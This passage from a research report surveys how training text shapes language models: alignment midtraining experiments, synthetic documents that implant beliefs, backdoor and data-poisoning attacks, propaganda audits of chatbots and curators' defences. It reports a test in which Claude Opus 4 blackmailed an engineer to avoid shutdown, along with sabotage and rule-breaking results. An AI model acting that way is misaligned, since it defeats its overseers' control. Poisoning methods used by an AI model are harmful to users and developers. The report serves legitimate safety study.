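OpenAI has no good explanation for why stories of misconduct sometimes improved behaviour. One suggestion is that both kinds of document make the model more familiar with the ways an AI can go wrong, which helps it learn good behaviour later. Either kind may also have made the model better at detecting when it was being tested, in which case it would score better without being more trustworthy in ordinary use.

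The two studies agree about questions that resemble the documents, and Tice and colleagues did not test chat conversations or long tasks, so the findings do not really contradict each other. The OpenAI result makes a good score on those questions much less reassuring, but it is only one result from one model. OpenAI says 340 million tokens may have been too few, different documents might work better, and adding them earlier might make the effect last.

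Follow-up work by members of Tice's team, some of it with Korbak, has found mixed results. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of these studies. In one, midtraining on a list of principles helped in several settings but helped less when the model had to resist pressure. In the other, midtraining influenced which traits a model carried over from later training, but the effect depended on the training settings and on cues in the prompt.

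### Anthropic's explanation for blackmail

Anthropic has reported much more encouraging results. In 2025 it published tests in which a model, working as an agent in a fictional company, discovered that an engineer was going to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, from May 2026, considers two explanations. Post-training might have rewarded such behaviour by mistake, or pretraining might have produced it and post-training failed to remove it. The company now thinks the second is largely right.

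In the technical article *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a different name than when it was called Claude. The researchers conclude that the model was partly treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and doing what it expected an AI in such a story to do.

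They then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, followed by ordinary chat examples. The model misbehaved significantly less often in tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, although the stories did not target these situations. A larger collection, which combined documents about the constitution with stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless.

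About 12,000 of the stories, some 30 million tokens, showed an AI with what the researchers call good mental health. The AI sets healthy boundaries, keeps its self-criticism under control and stays calm in hard conversations, and the narrator explains the AI's thinking. Adding these stories reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the mental health theme matters or whether any stories about a kind AI would have the same effect.

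### The dispute over science fiction

In the technical article, Anthropic says that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. It was less careful on social media, where it named the original source of the behaviour as "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That claim spread widely under headlines such as Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026).

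Critics on AI safety forums answered that the experiments don't show that bad stories caused the problem, because good stories can improve a model even if they didn't. The blackmail might also have come from human examples. Many novels and news reports describe employees who use a secret to save their jobs, and a model could apply the same plot to itself. The scenario suggests such a plot, because a character in a story who discovers an affair just before he is dismissed will probably use it.

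The critics also point out that conversations about ethical dilemmas worked best, better than stories. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on conversations in which a user faces such a dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the model as much as about 85 million tokens of scenarios written to resemble the test.

Defenders of Anthropic reply that the best remedy for a behaviour need not reveal its cause, since ethical advice might correct a habit wherever the model picked it up. The stories show that changing a model's expectations about AI changes its behaviour and that the change survives later training, which makes the science fiction explanation more plausible. The effect of the name also supports that explanation, but less clearly, because Anthropic's safety training was about Claude. A model with any other name would be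 further from that training even if nobody had written a story about an evil AI.

The evidence for an effect of pretraining is stronger than the evidence for an effect of fiction. To test the role of fiction, a developer would have to remove stories about evil AI from the pretraining data, leave in stories about human blackmailers, and run the same blackmail scenario. The filtered model from Tice and colleagues comes closest, but their blocklist also removed research and ordinary news about AI, and their model was too weak for the scenario.

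Some critics worry that the claim will discourage people from writing about the dangers of AI. They argue that companies choose their own training data and are responsible for what their models learn from it. Both research teams propose adding better text, which a developer can do without anyone else's cooperation, and neither asks anyone to stop writing about these dangers. A member of Tice's team said that the effect is real but may not be the most important risk.

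### How deeply models learn the text

Researchers can also give a model beliefs that nobody holds. In synthetic document finetuning, a language model writes many articles, reports and other texts that treat an invented claim as true, and another model trains on them. Baines and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that implanted beliefs this way, and a later study which found that models can learn a claim poorly when the documents contain negations. Writers may therefore have trouble teaching models that a claim is false.

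The form of the text also matters. Kutasov and colleagues gave models the same information about Claude's constitution either as documents or as chats in which the assistant explained it. Models trained on the documents recalled the information better and made up less. The researchers attribute this to models getting most of their knowledge from documents, while chats mainly teach them how an assistant talks. A chat full of unfamiliar claims might teach a model that assistants make things up.

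After training on the documents, however, models gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude believes than when they asked what "you" believe. The models had learned facts about a character called Claude but did not fully treat those facts as describing themselves.

Baines and colleagues show how much a model's behaviour can differ from what it knows. They invented a world in which an AI assigns ships' crews to trading voyages. The AI must follow a charter that bases the choice partly on which crew has had the least work that year, and not on price. The researchers trained a model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew, so the examples were consistent with both following the charter and saving money.

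When the charter and the price later pointed to different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The examples had been consistent with choosing by either one, so the documents had determined which the model followed. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it still recited the charter and said it preferred following rules to making a profit, about as often as before.

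The documents did less to teach rules that the fine-tuning examples left out. Two of the charter's seven clauses appeared only in the documents. Training on the documents raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53% in the large model and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion weights. The gains shrank when the researchers removed stories of dispatchers applying the two clauses and kept only general descriptions of them. Text meant to teach a model a behavior therefore probably works better when it shows somebody doing it.

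Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In another model, the documents increased how often it followed the charter by 34 points after fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. A version that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheaper crew.

### Compassion for animals

The campaigners behind the animal compassion contests have also trained models. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used about 3,000 synthetic documents to train Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that also scores entries in their contest. The documents mostly imitate institutional reports. They describe organisations that consider animal welfare and get better results, without any direct instruction to care about animals.

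The model trained on the documents scored 77% on a test of 26 questions about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with a similar message. It also became more compassionate towards humans, whom the documents did not discuss. However, the documents supplied about 5.1 million tokens of relevant text and the answers only 190,000, so the comparison is weak evidence about which form works better. The same Gemini model wrote the documents and graded the test, and it may have given higher scores to phrasing like its own.

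The advantage disappeared after the researchers trained both models on 5,000 ordinary instructions and answers unrelated to animals. Commercial post-training is far longer, although a company could also use far more documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh conclude that developers might have to take special steps to preserve values a model has learned from documents.

This result fits with the others if later training determines whether the documents' effect lasts. Anthropic followed its documents with reinforcement learning that rewarded the same kind of conduct, and their effect lasted. The charter documents lost their influence when a few examples contradicted them, much as training on German questions with English answers removed Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor. In the OpenAI and animal experiments, later training neither supported nor opposed the documents, and most of the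 effect faded. No team has directly compared these three kinds of later training, and the studies differ in many other ways.

### Amounts an outsider could supply

In all these experiments, the researchers put the text straight into the training data and chose when the model would train on it.

| Experiment | Text added | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues, throughout | 5.5 billion tokens | Pretraining and midtraining |
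| Tice and colleagues, late | 500 million | During or after midtraining |
| OpenAI | 340 million | Between pretraining and reasoning training |
| Baines and colleagues, main test | 190 million | Before fine-tuning |
| Kutasov and colleagues, first story test | 14 million | Before chat training |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 5.1 million | Before further instruction training |

A group that published its text on the web would have to rely on crawlers to collect it and filters to keep it. By late 2025, Common Crawl held perhaps 5,400 pages from the English-language Pravda site that would pass filters like those for Olmo 3. If each page had 900 tokens, that would be about 5 million tokens, as much as Brazilek and Tidmarsh used but a hundredth of what Tice's late models received.

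The text would also be far more diluted than in these experiments. Synthetic documents made up about 1% of the data in Tice's main experiment, half of it in the charter experiment and all of it in OpenAI's midtraining stage. Five million tokens would be about 0.00008% of a pretraining mix the size of Olmo 3's. To reach 1%, a group would need about 59 billion tokens in the finished mix, 67 times the size of Silverbook's collection of rewritten stories.

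Nobody has tested whether a model's behavior depends on the share of training text meant to improve it or on the total amount. Silverbook's first collection is larger than what most of these experiments used, so it could have a similar effect if only the amount mattered, as is nearly the case for a simple backdoor. But a story about a good AI, unlike a backdoor, competes with everything else people have written about AI, and there is a lot of it. The blocklist in Tice's experiment removed about 46 billion tokens from a pretraining set less than a tenth the size of Olmo 3's.

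An outsider also can't choose the stage of training in which their text is used. The experiments with smaller amounts of text all added it late, with little other training afterward, but a crawled page usually ends up in the long first stage, if a developer keeps it at all. Silverbook avoided both problems by giving his stories to Geodesic Research, which used them in midtraining.

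## Audits of chatbots in use

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial chatbot, so they study its answers. In an audit, researchers choose questions, put them to one or more chatbots and code the answers, for example as repeating a false claim, refuting it or declining to answer. They usually report a percentage, which depends heavily on three of their decisions.

Auditors have to decide how to word their questions. If a user asks whether Volodymyr Zelensky banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social, a chatbot can answer no. If the user asks why he banned it, the chatbot has to contradict the user first. Auditors also have to decide whether to leave web search on. With search on, the audit measures what the chatbot can find that day as well as what its model has learned. Finally, they have to decide how to count an answer such as "Russian sites claim this, but there is no evidence for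 it", which mentions the claim and may link to a propaganda site, but doesn't endorse the claim.

### NewsGuard's 33%

NewsGuard published the best-known audit in March 2025. Sadeghi and Blachez picked 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread and tested ten chatbots on each, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. They asked about each story in three ways: neutrally (an "innocent" prompt), by assuming it was true and requesting more details (a "leading" prompt), and by trying to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards (a "malign" prompt). Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false story, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither.

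The 33% may not measure Pravda's influence, though people often treat it that way. Only 56 of the answers linked to false Pravda stories, and some of those refuted the claim, so at least 95 of the roughly 151 false answers had no such link. Some links are missing because two of the chatbots never cite sources. But Pravda copies its material from other publishers, so a chatbot could also have found a story on the site Pravda copied it from.

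In NewsGuard's regular audit for the same month, *March 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), 11 chatbots repeated false claims about the news 30.9% of the time. The comparison is rough, and some of those claims may also have come from Pravda, but the two figures are close enough to suggest that chatbots repeated false news in general about as often as they repeated Pravda's claims.

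The figure for Pravda also fell quickly. According to NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time, counting non-answers as failures. The March figure, counted the same way, was 52%. The chatbots may have improved, or the stories in the May audit may have been easier to refute.

Some newspapers took the audit as evidence about training, as in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots*. Sadeghi and Blachez are partly responsible, because they write mainly about retrieval but also explain how propaganda could saturate training data. One of their examples shows that the chatbot was using search, because it cited a Pravda article from 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published the audit. Without search, the model would have had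 to be trained on the article and released within those two weeks.

### A second audit with a much lower figure

For *LLMs grooming or data voids*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 13 questions in English on 22 April 2025. They asked the questions four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, because chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. Each chatbot could search the web or answer without searching.

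| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Material | 15 false stories, three prompts each | 13 questions, eight times each |
| Wording | Neutral, leading or malign | Neutral, with a request for "yes" or "no" |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Counted as false | Repeats the claim, even with a warning | Confirms the claim |
| False answers | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers linking to Pravda | 12% | 8% |

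The wording of the prompts probably explains most of the difference. Sadeghi and Blachez give "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" as an example prompt, and six of their ten chatbots repeated the story as fact. Alyukov and colleagues asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", and none of the 32 answers linked to Pravda. Neither team breaks down its false answers by type of prompt. If NewsGuard's neutral prompts had produced false answers 5% of the time, the rate for its leading and malign prompts would have to be about 48% to give the overall figure. That is plausible, since malign prompts are requests for misinformation.

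Alyukov and colleagues also included three general questions about claims that many news organisations had already refuted, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and questions like these lower the average.

The difference in counting probably matters less. Among the answers that linked to Pravda without supporting the claim, ten described conflicting reports and ten called the claim unverified. NewsGuard might have counted some of these as misinformation, but counting all 20 would raise the rate only from 5% to about 10%.

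Timing may also have played a part. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report, which had been online for more than six weeks, so a chatbot that searched for those stories could find NewsGuard's refutation of them.

NewsGuard's percentage is therefore closer to the failure rate when some users push chatbots towards a falsehood, while the lower percentage is closer to the rate when a curious person asks neutrally. Neither is an estimate for ordinary use, because few people ask a chatbot about the stories in either list.

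### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots link to Pravda because of data voids, topics on which few reliable sources compete with it. They would expect Pravda links in answers to many kinds of question if the network had successfully groomed the models, but all 34 links appeared in answers to five narrow questions.

| Question | Chatbot | Answers with Pravda links, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
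| Did Azov fighters burn an effigy of Trump? | Grok-2 | 6 |
| Did a Ukrainian defence official steal $46 million? | Copilot | 8 |
| Are US laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia? | Copilot | 8 |
| Are there NATO facilities and officers in Odesa? | Copilot | 8 |
| Does the Pentagon supervise 13 such laboratories in Armenia? | Copilot | 4 |

The best evidence comes from two questions that differ by one word. Copilot linked to Pravda every time the researchers asked about American biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, but no chatbot did when they asked about such laboratories in Ukraine. Journalists have covered the Ukrainian claim at length and the Armenian one much less.

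The evidence is weaker than 416 answers would suggest, though. Copilot's answers to the same question were nearly identical, so eight of them provide little more evidence than one. Even if the type of question made no difference, there would be about a 20% chance that the five questions whose answers contained links, out of 13 asked, included none of the three general ones. Alyukov and colleagues describe the audit as preliminary.

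Data voids and deliberate manipulation can also go together. A publisher that puts out thousands of articles on obscure subjects will fill many voids, whether or not it plans to. Alyukov and colleagues think Pravda has no such plan, because it copies pro-Russian material regardless of whether Western media have covered the subject. By contrast, ISD's researchers, who audited ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, believe that Russian propaganda has targeted and exploited data voids, according to Briefly's *Chatbots Are Pushing Sanctioned Russian Propaganda*. Either way, Copilot could not have linked to a Pravda page about Armenia if Pravda hadn't published one.

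The audit provides little evidence about training. A link suggests that a chatbot retrieved the page, but a model that had learned a claim in training could repeat it without a link. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and never linked to Pravda. It might have learned the claims in training, found them on other sites or guessed. It was also the least consistent chatbot, and its answers to the same question differed 17% of the time. The researchers think guessing is unlikely to explain the overall results, because several chatbots got the same questions wrong and none of them invented web addresses.

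### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page for his own website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, citing an invented championship in South Dakota. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google were repeating his ranking to anyone who asked within 24 hours. Claude did not repeat it.

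*Poisoning AI Training Data*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), quotes Germain's account of the test. Despite the title, the details in the account point to retrieval rather than training. A new page takes at least weeks to reach a released model through training. Germain also says that the chatbots sometimes flagged the page as a possible joke, and seemed to take it more seriously for a while after he added that it was not satire. Editing a page can change what a search tool reads next, but not the weights of a model that has already been trained.

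Germain had found an almost perfect data void. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's figures for searches on the subject are a flat line. His page had no competition until Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival ranking with herself first. The chatbot she tried to fool still named Germain. He thinks his claim had more support by then, from his own BBC article and several blog posts, even though that article said the claim was false.

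Germain repeated the trick with a page about invented traffic officers who are good at hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for the subject during the recording, Google's AI summary described Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland directing traffic with hoops. He also found companies using the method for health products and financial services, where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

Retrieval lets people manipulate chatbots this way quickly and with little effort, but the effect is also easy to undo. On the day of Schneier's post, one of his readers asked Grok about hot-dog-eating journalists, and Grok answered that Germain had made it all up. Germain's page and the articles about it may still end up in training data, and a later model could learn the ranking, the fact that it was a hoax, or both.

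### State media and the language of the question

Waight and colleagues come closer to separating training from retrieval by combining audits of commercial chatbots with tests that don't involve search. They matched Chinese government scripts to pages in a training set and found that commercial models could complete phrases from state media. A page counted as a match if its five-word sequences were similar enough to those in a state media article, according to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data*. By this measure, pages about political leaders matched far more often than the average Chinese page, while pages about football and the weather matched about as often as the average.

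The training test with Llama 2 13B compared government-scripted Chinese news with unscripted Chinese articles from state-controlled media on the same subjects and dates, and with a random sample of Chinese web pages. All three made the model more favourable to the Chinese government, so some of the effect comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. The scripted articles had a stronger effect, which suggests that the government's wording also made a difference.

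After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered "Is China an autocracy?" by calling China a democracy. The original model and the one trained on random web pages both called it an autocracy. The shift was largest in Chinese. It carried over more to Japanese than to other languages because written Chinese and Japanese share many tokens.

If commercial models had trained on the same kind of text, they should speak more favourably of China's government in Chinese than in English. To test this, the researchers put 70 questions about China to GPT-3.5 in both languages, translated each pair of answers into the same language and asked nine research assistants which was more favourable, without telling them which language each answer was originally in. The assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time. For questions not about China, they chose it about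 half the time, so the model was not simply more positive in Chinese.

A language model then judged larger sets of answers. It chose the Chinese version 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The GPT-3.5 result is close to the human judges' result, which gives some reason to trust the automatic judge. The pattern also held for questions that users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

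The researchers extended the audit to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. In countries with less press freedom, models' answers about the government were more favourable in the local language than in English. In countries with the most press freedom, the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones or slightly more critical. The result held when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese in the comparison.

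This last audit shows only a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. People there may avoid criticising the government online out of fear, which would make the web text more favourable even if no training set included state newspapers. Waight and colleagues might also count that as an effect of media control, but it would differ from a model learning the government's own words. Search could produce the same pattern, since a chatbot that searches in Chinese will find more Chinese state media. The training test and the phrase completions show that the effect does not need search.

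### Influence without a plan

The scripted newspaper articles and the study app are both for human readers. Waight and colleagues say that the process by which such material influences models is similar to data poisoning but doesn't require intent, and they believe the influence so far has been unintentional. Princeton SPIA (2026) quotes one of them, Brandon Stewart, saying more cautiously that state efforts can "sometimes unintentionally" influence models.

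People read these texts, which is consistent with this belief. But the audits couldn't reveal a motive, because a model learns the same thing from an article whether its writer had readers or crawlers in mind. The newspapers' plan to persuade readers also doesn't depend on keeping the curators of training data unaware of it, so publishing these articles is not much like poisoning, even though many of them hide the government's role from readers.

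Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence if it publishes a great deal, words its main ideas consistently and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and mostly confined to one country. The Pravda network meets the first two conditions, but its English pages compete with most of the world's news. The researchers also found signs of institutional influence in what models say about countries' vaccination schedules, so the mechanism is not limited to propaganda. They warn that governments may start to use it deliberately once they know it works.

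### Audits of current models

Waight and colleagues ran their audits in 2023 and 2024, on models that companies have since replaced. Messing, one of the researchers, repeated several of the tests on current models in 2026. Across 38 countries, answers tended to favour the government more where the press was less free (a correlation of −0.89). All the models he tested still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. They also completed state media phrases much more often than the older models did. He expected this because larger models memorise more, so the increase doesn't show that training sets now contain more state media.

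DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was strongly favourable to China in both languages. Checking only for a difference between languages would not have revealed this. Chinese regulation and the developer's choices could also have shaped the model's answers, which makes them poor evidence about the effect of web text.

Audits in 2026 of how chatbots handle false news stories have been more encouraging. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia that had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots did surprisingly well when tested that summer. The AI summaries that some search engines put above their results did less well, though this varied by product. Most of the stories were probably too recent to be in the models' training data, so the audit mainly measured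 how well the systems search and judge what they find.

A month earlier, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reported researchers' findings that Gemini and other chatbots had cited a banned pro-Russian outlet. The two reports are compatible because a chatbot can cite a propaganda site and still reject its claim, as most of the answers with Pravda links did in Alyukov's audit. Good results on 30 stories also don't rule out bad ones on others.

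### Attributing an answer to training

Before attributing an answer to training, auditors would have to make sure the chatbot didn't search the web. An answer without links doesn't prove this, because a chatbot may use a page without citing it. Auditors could send questions to the model through a developer's interface with no search tool attached, or download an open model and run it offline. They should also start a new conversation for each question so that earlier ones can't influence the answer.

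Auditors would then need to know when the model's training data ends and when the claim first appeared. A model can't have learned a claim in training if its data ends before anyone published the claim. Auditors can therefore test one model whose data ends before the claim appeared and another whose data ends after it.

The newer model may agree with false claims more often for other reasons, such as a stronger general tendency to agree with users. Auditors therefore also need to test false claims that nobody has planted but that are about as plausible and obscure as the planted ones. Suppose a chatbot explains why Zelensky banned Truth Social, which is a false claim that was planted. If it also invents a reason why he banned a chess app, which no website has claimed, the first answer may show only that the chatbot accepts whatever a user assumes.

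With both kinds of claim and both models, auditors can estimate the effect of training as

effect = (P₂ − P₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

where P is how often a model agrees with the planted claims, C is how often it agrees with the comparison claims, and 1 and 2 stand for the older and newer model. Suppose agreement with the planted claims rises from 6% to 20% and agreement with the comparison claims rises from 5% to 11%. The planted claims have gained 14 points and the others 6, which leaves 8 points for training. This assumes that everything else that changed between the models affected both kinds of claim equally.

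Such an audit would have to be much larger than the ones above. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 10%, auditors would need about 430 independent answers for each kind of claim. Repeating 13 questions many times wouldn't be enough, since most chatbots give nearly the same answer each time.

The most reliable audit would be an experiment in which auditors wrote several hundred harmless falsehoods like Germain's about traffic officers, published a random half of them, and tested later models on all of them. They would have to keep the experiment secret until the tests were over, because news reports about the hoax would also enter the training data. With an open model whose training data is published, such as Olmo 3, they could also check which pages had been included. If the pages were included but the finished assistant rejected the claims, testing the base model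 would show whether it had never learned them or had lost them in post-training.

Even this would not show that a model had learned a claim from the Pravda network, because the same story may have come from TASS or a Telegram channel. To check that, auditors could turn off search and test whether the model completes text found only in Pravda's copies, such as an odd phrase from its automatic translations.

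## Defences for people who build training sets

An audit can reveal a planted claim only after a model has learned it. Developers can act earlier, while they collect web pages, extract and filter the text, and train the model. They already remove duplicates and low-quality text for other reasons, and researchers have tested how well those steps work against planted text. Many measures designed specifically against poisoning are still proposals.

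In May 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and five agencies from the United States, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance on securing AI data. The guidance gathers many of the proposals but reports no new tests. The agencies call web-scale filtering a "best-effort endeavor" and say prescribing precise methods is not yet practical. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), a notice from one of the American agencies, recommends the guidance to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. These organisations mainly use AI systems and don't train large models on web text.

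### Collecting pages

A curator can check whether a file has changed by comparing its hash with one recorded earlier. Carlini and colleagues proposed this for image collections, where someone who buys an expired domain can replace the images. Two collections already came with hashes, but most of the popular download scripts for them did not check the hashes. The researchers therefore added a check to img2dataset, the program that made 75% of the requests to the domains they had bought.

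The hash check stops this attack but also throws away many good images. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of a 2018 collection of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals' hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, in most cases probably because a site had resized or recompressed them.

Hashes are less useful for web text, because nobody has a trusted original of Common Crawl to compare it with, and legitimate pages change all the time. The agencies recommend that organisations sign their data when they receive it and log every later change. This would reveal changes an intruder made to the stored files, but not a comment that somebody posted before the crawl.

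To protect Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggest making its snapshots less predictable. The software could copy articles in random order over a longer period. Suppose volunteers take Δ hours on average to undo vandalism and the snapshot takes T hours. A bad edit then gets in only if the software happens to copy the article during those Δ hours, so the share of articles protected is about

1 − Δ/T

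Volunteers on English Wikipedia take about 2.5 hours on average to revert a bad edit, so spreading the snapshot over 24 hours would protect roughly 90% of articles. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it, which would catch 90% of bad edits. Holding it for five minutes catches 50%.

The researchers calculated these figures from past edits and did not try either method on a real snapshot. The figures cover only vandalism that somebody eventually noticed, and a subtle error could outlast any waiting period. A day's delay is a minor inconvenience, but it would do little for a model like Olmo 3, because so little of its training data comes from Wikipedia.

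DFRLab recommends auditing Common Crawl and removing known propaganda before training. This takes little extra work because pipelines already drop addresses on lists of spam and adult sites. Adding the English-language Pravda site's address to these lists would remove all of the roughly 40,000 pages DFRLab counted and almost no honest text.

But investigators can list a site only after they find it, and the list doesn't cover copies on other sites, which made up most of the state-written text that Waight and colleagues found. A developer could search for the wording instead, as that team did, but this might also remove independent newspapers that quote it.

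### Separating comments from articles

Graf and colleagues propose that extraction tools recognise comments and either drop them or filter them separately from the article, for example by quality or age. They did not test this, but it looks practical. They found WordPress on 85% of the pages with comments, so a tool that checked for the code of a few common platforms would recognise most comments.

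Website owners could reduce the problem earlier by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and moderating what they write. WordPress could also help, since it runs on about four-fifths of the pages that accept comments from people without an account.

Dropping every comment would nearly close this route into training data, but it would also remove a lot of good text. On a repair forum, comments make up most of the content. A reader's comment that a certain glue damages old reeds may be worth more than the accordion article it corrects. Filtering comments separately from articles could keep such corrections, though a 40-word comment contains very little text for a quality classifier to score.

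### Duplicates and low-quality text

Deduplication removes a campaign's identical articles but not its reworded ones, and quality filters mainly catch text that looks strange. A quality classifier caught all the gibberish that Bouaziz and colleagues had planted to carry a secret, but they had not tried to disguise it, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier would catch fluent text. One comment planted by Graf and colleagues claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, yet the page it appeared on scored about 300 times the quality threshold.

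Researchers have tried more specialised detectors on the example conversations that developers use for fine-tuning. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers mixed 100 planted examples with 5,040 ordinary ones from a collection of mathematics problems.

The experiment tested anomaly detectors, which look for statistically unusual examples, and a language model that judged each example's quality. Most of these methods found none of the planted examples. The best scored 0.378 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of planted examples caught with the share of flagged examples that were planted. It flagged about 2% of the data, so it must have caught roughly 38 of the 100 planted examples and wrongly flagged about 65 ordinary ones.

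Another method discards the examples that a model predicts worst during training, on the theory that models learn clean examples faster than planted ones. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes a test on 10,000 examples, 1% of them planted to teach the model to refuse certain requests. Discarding the worst-predicted half removed 48% of the planted examples, about as many as discarding half at random would. The planted examples did not stand out because refusals are easy to learn.

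A detector may do better by comparing examples with one another, because planted examples have to push a model in the same direction, so they tend to have something in common. *TraceGuard* (2026) applies this idea to collections of captioned images. In tests of 19 configurations, it suppressed a wide range of attacks and kept more of the clean data than some competing methods. However, it also flagged examples in collections that contained nothing planted, and the tests did not cover web text for pretraining.

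### Judging the source

A curator may learn more from a document's source than from its text, since the same words can be honest or planted. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages that accept comments from people without accounts. If such pages had a fifth of the normal chance of inclusion, about 50 of every 250 documents planted on them would be included on average. Honest pages of the same kind, many of them small blogs, would also lose four-fifths of their influence.

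The agencies recommend content credentials, which are signed records of who made a file and how it has changed. They note that credentials don't show whether the content is true. Credentials would help a curator recognise a known author, but the accordion repairer is unlikely to have any, so a curator who required them would discard her page.

Graf and colleagues also propose comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and treating newly added comments as a higher risk. A burst of similar additions on unrelated sites would be more suspicious than a single one. But Common Crawl usually captures only some of a site's pages each time, so many pages have no earlier copy. Pages also change for ordinary reasons, and Carlini and colleagues know of no realistic limit on how much a legitimate page might change between visits.

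Limiting how much each source contributes would help against attacks that rely on volume. A cap of 1,000 pages per site would cut the English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl from 40,000 to 1,000. It would help less against a backdoor that needs only 250 documents. The curator would also need to know which sites belong to the same network, since the Pravda network has 88. A uniform cap would remove most of Wikipedia and most newspaper archives, so the curator would have to exempt trusted sources.

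The agencies also suggest relying on consensus, for example by trusting an image caption only if it appears on many sites. This makes an attacker do more work, but sites that repeat a claim may not be independent. The Pravda network, for example, puts the same article on dozens of sites. A consensus rule would also exclude accurate information that few people have written about. Graf and colleagues and the agencies propose all of these source-based measures but report no tests of them on a training set.

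### Rewriting by machine

Graf and colleagues tested whether rewriting web pages with a language model, as some developers do, removes planted text. For each of four kinds of attack, they planted text in 257 to 310 pages that had already passed the quality filters. GPT-4o mini then paraphrased the pages in the style of Wikipedia, up to 225 words at a time.

| Planted text | What the researchers looked for afterwards | Documents that still had it |
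|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and garbled characters | 1.2% |
| Repetition of the prompt after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The content of the answer | 70.0% |
| Claim that one brand is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing training text preserves its meaning and discards odd strings, so it defends well against backdoors but poorly against belief manipulation. If the text pairs a trigger with harmful answers, paraphrasing removes the trigger, so the answers can no longer teach a model to comply only when it appears, but most of the harmful content remains.

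The researchers measured what remained in the documents after rewriting, but they did not train any models on the rewritten text to see how it would affect them. They also did not check how often honest claims survive. If paraphrasing removes a third of those too, the fall in planted claims is not evidence that it removes them selectively.

Rewriting a training set the size of Olmo 3's would be expensive, because a developer would have to generate trillions of tokens. Rewriting also replaces many writers' voices with one model's, which may be harmless for a page about glue but would spoil a novel or a text in dialect. A careless paraphrase could also introduce new errors.

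### Removing a whole topic

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of filtering by topic. It aimed to keep models from learning facts related to biological weapons, rather than to remove planted text. A language model extracted a list of terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Training documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, passed without further checks, and a small classifier assessed the rest.

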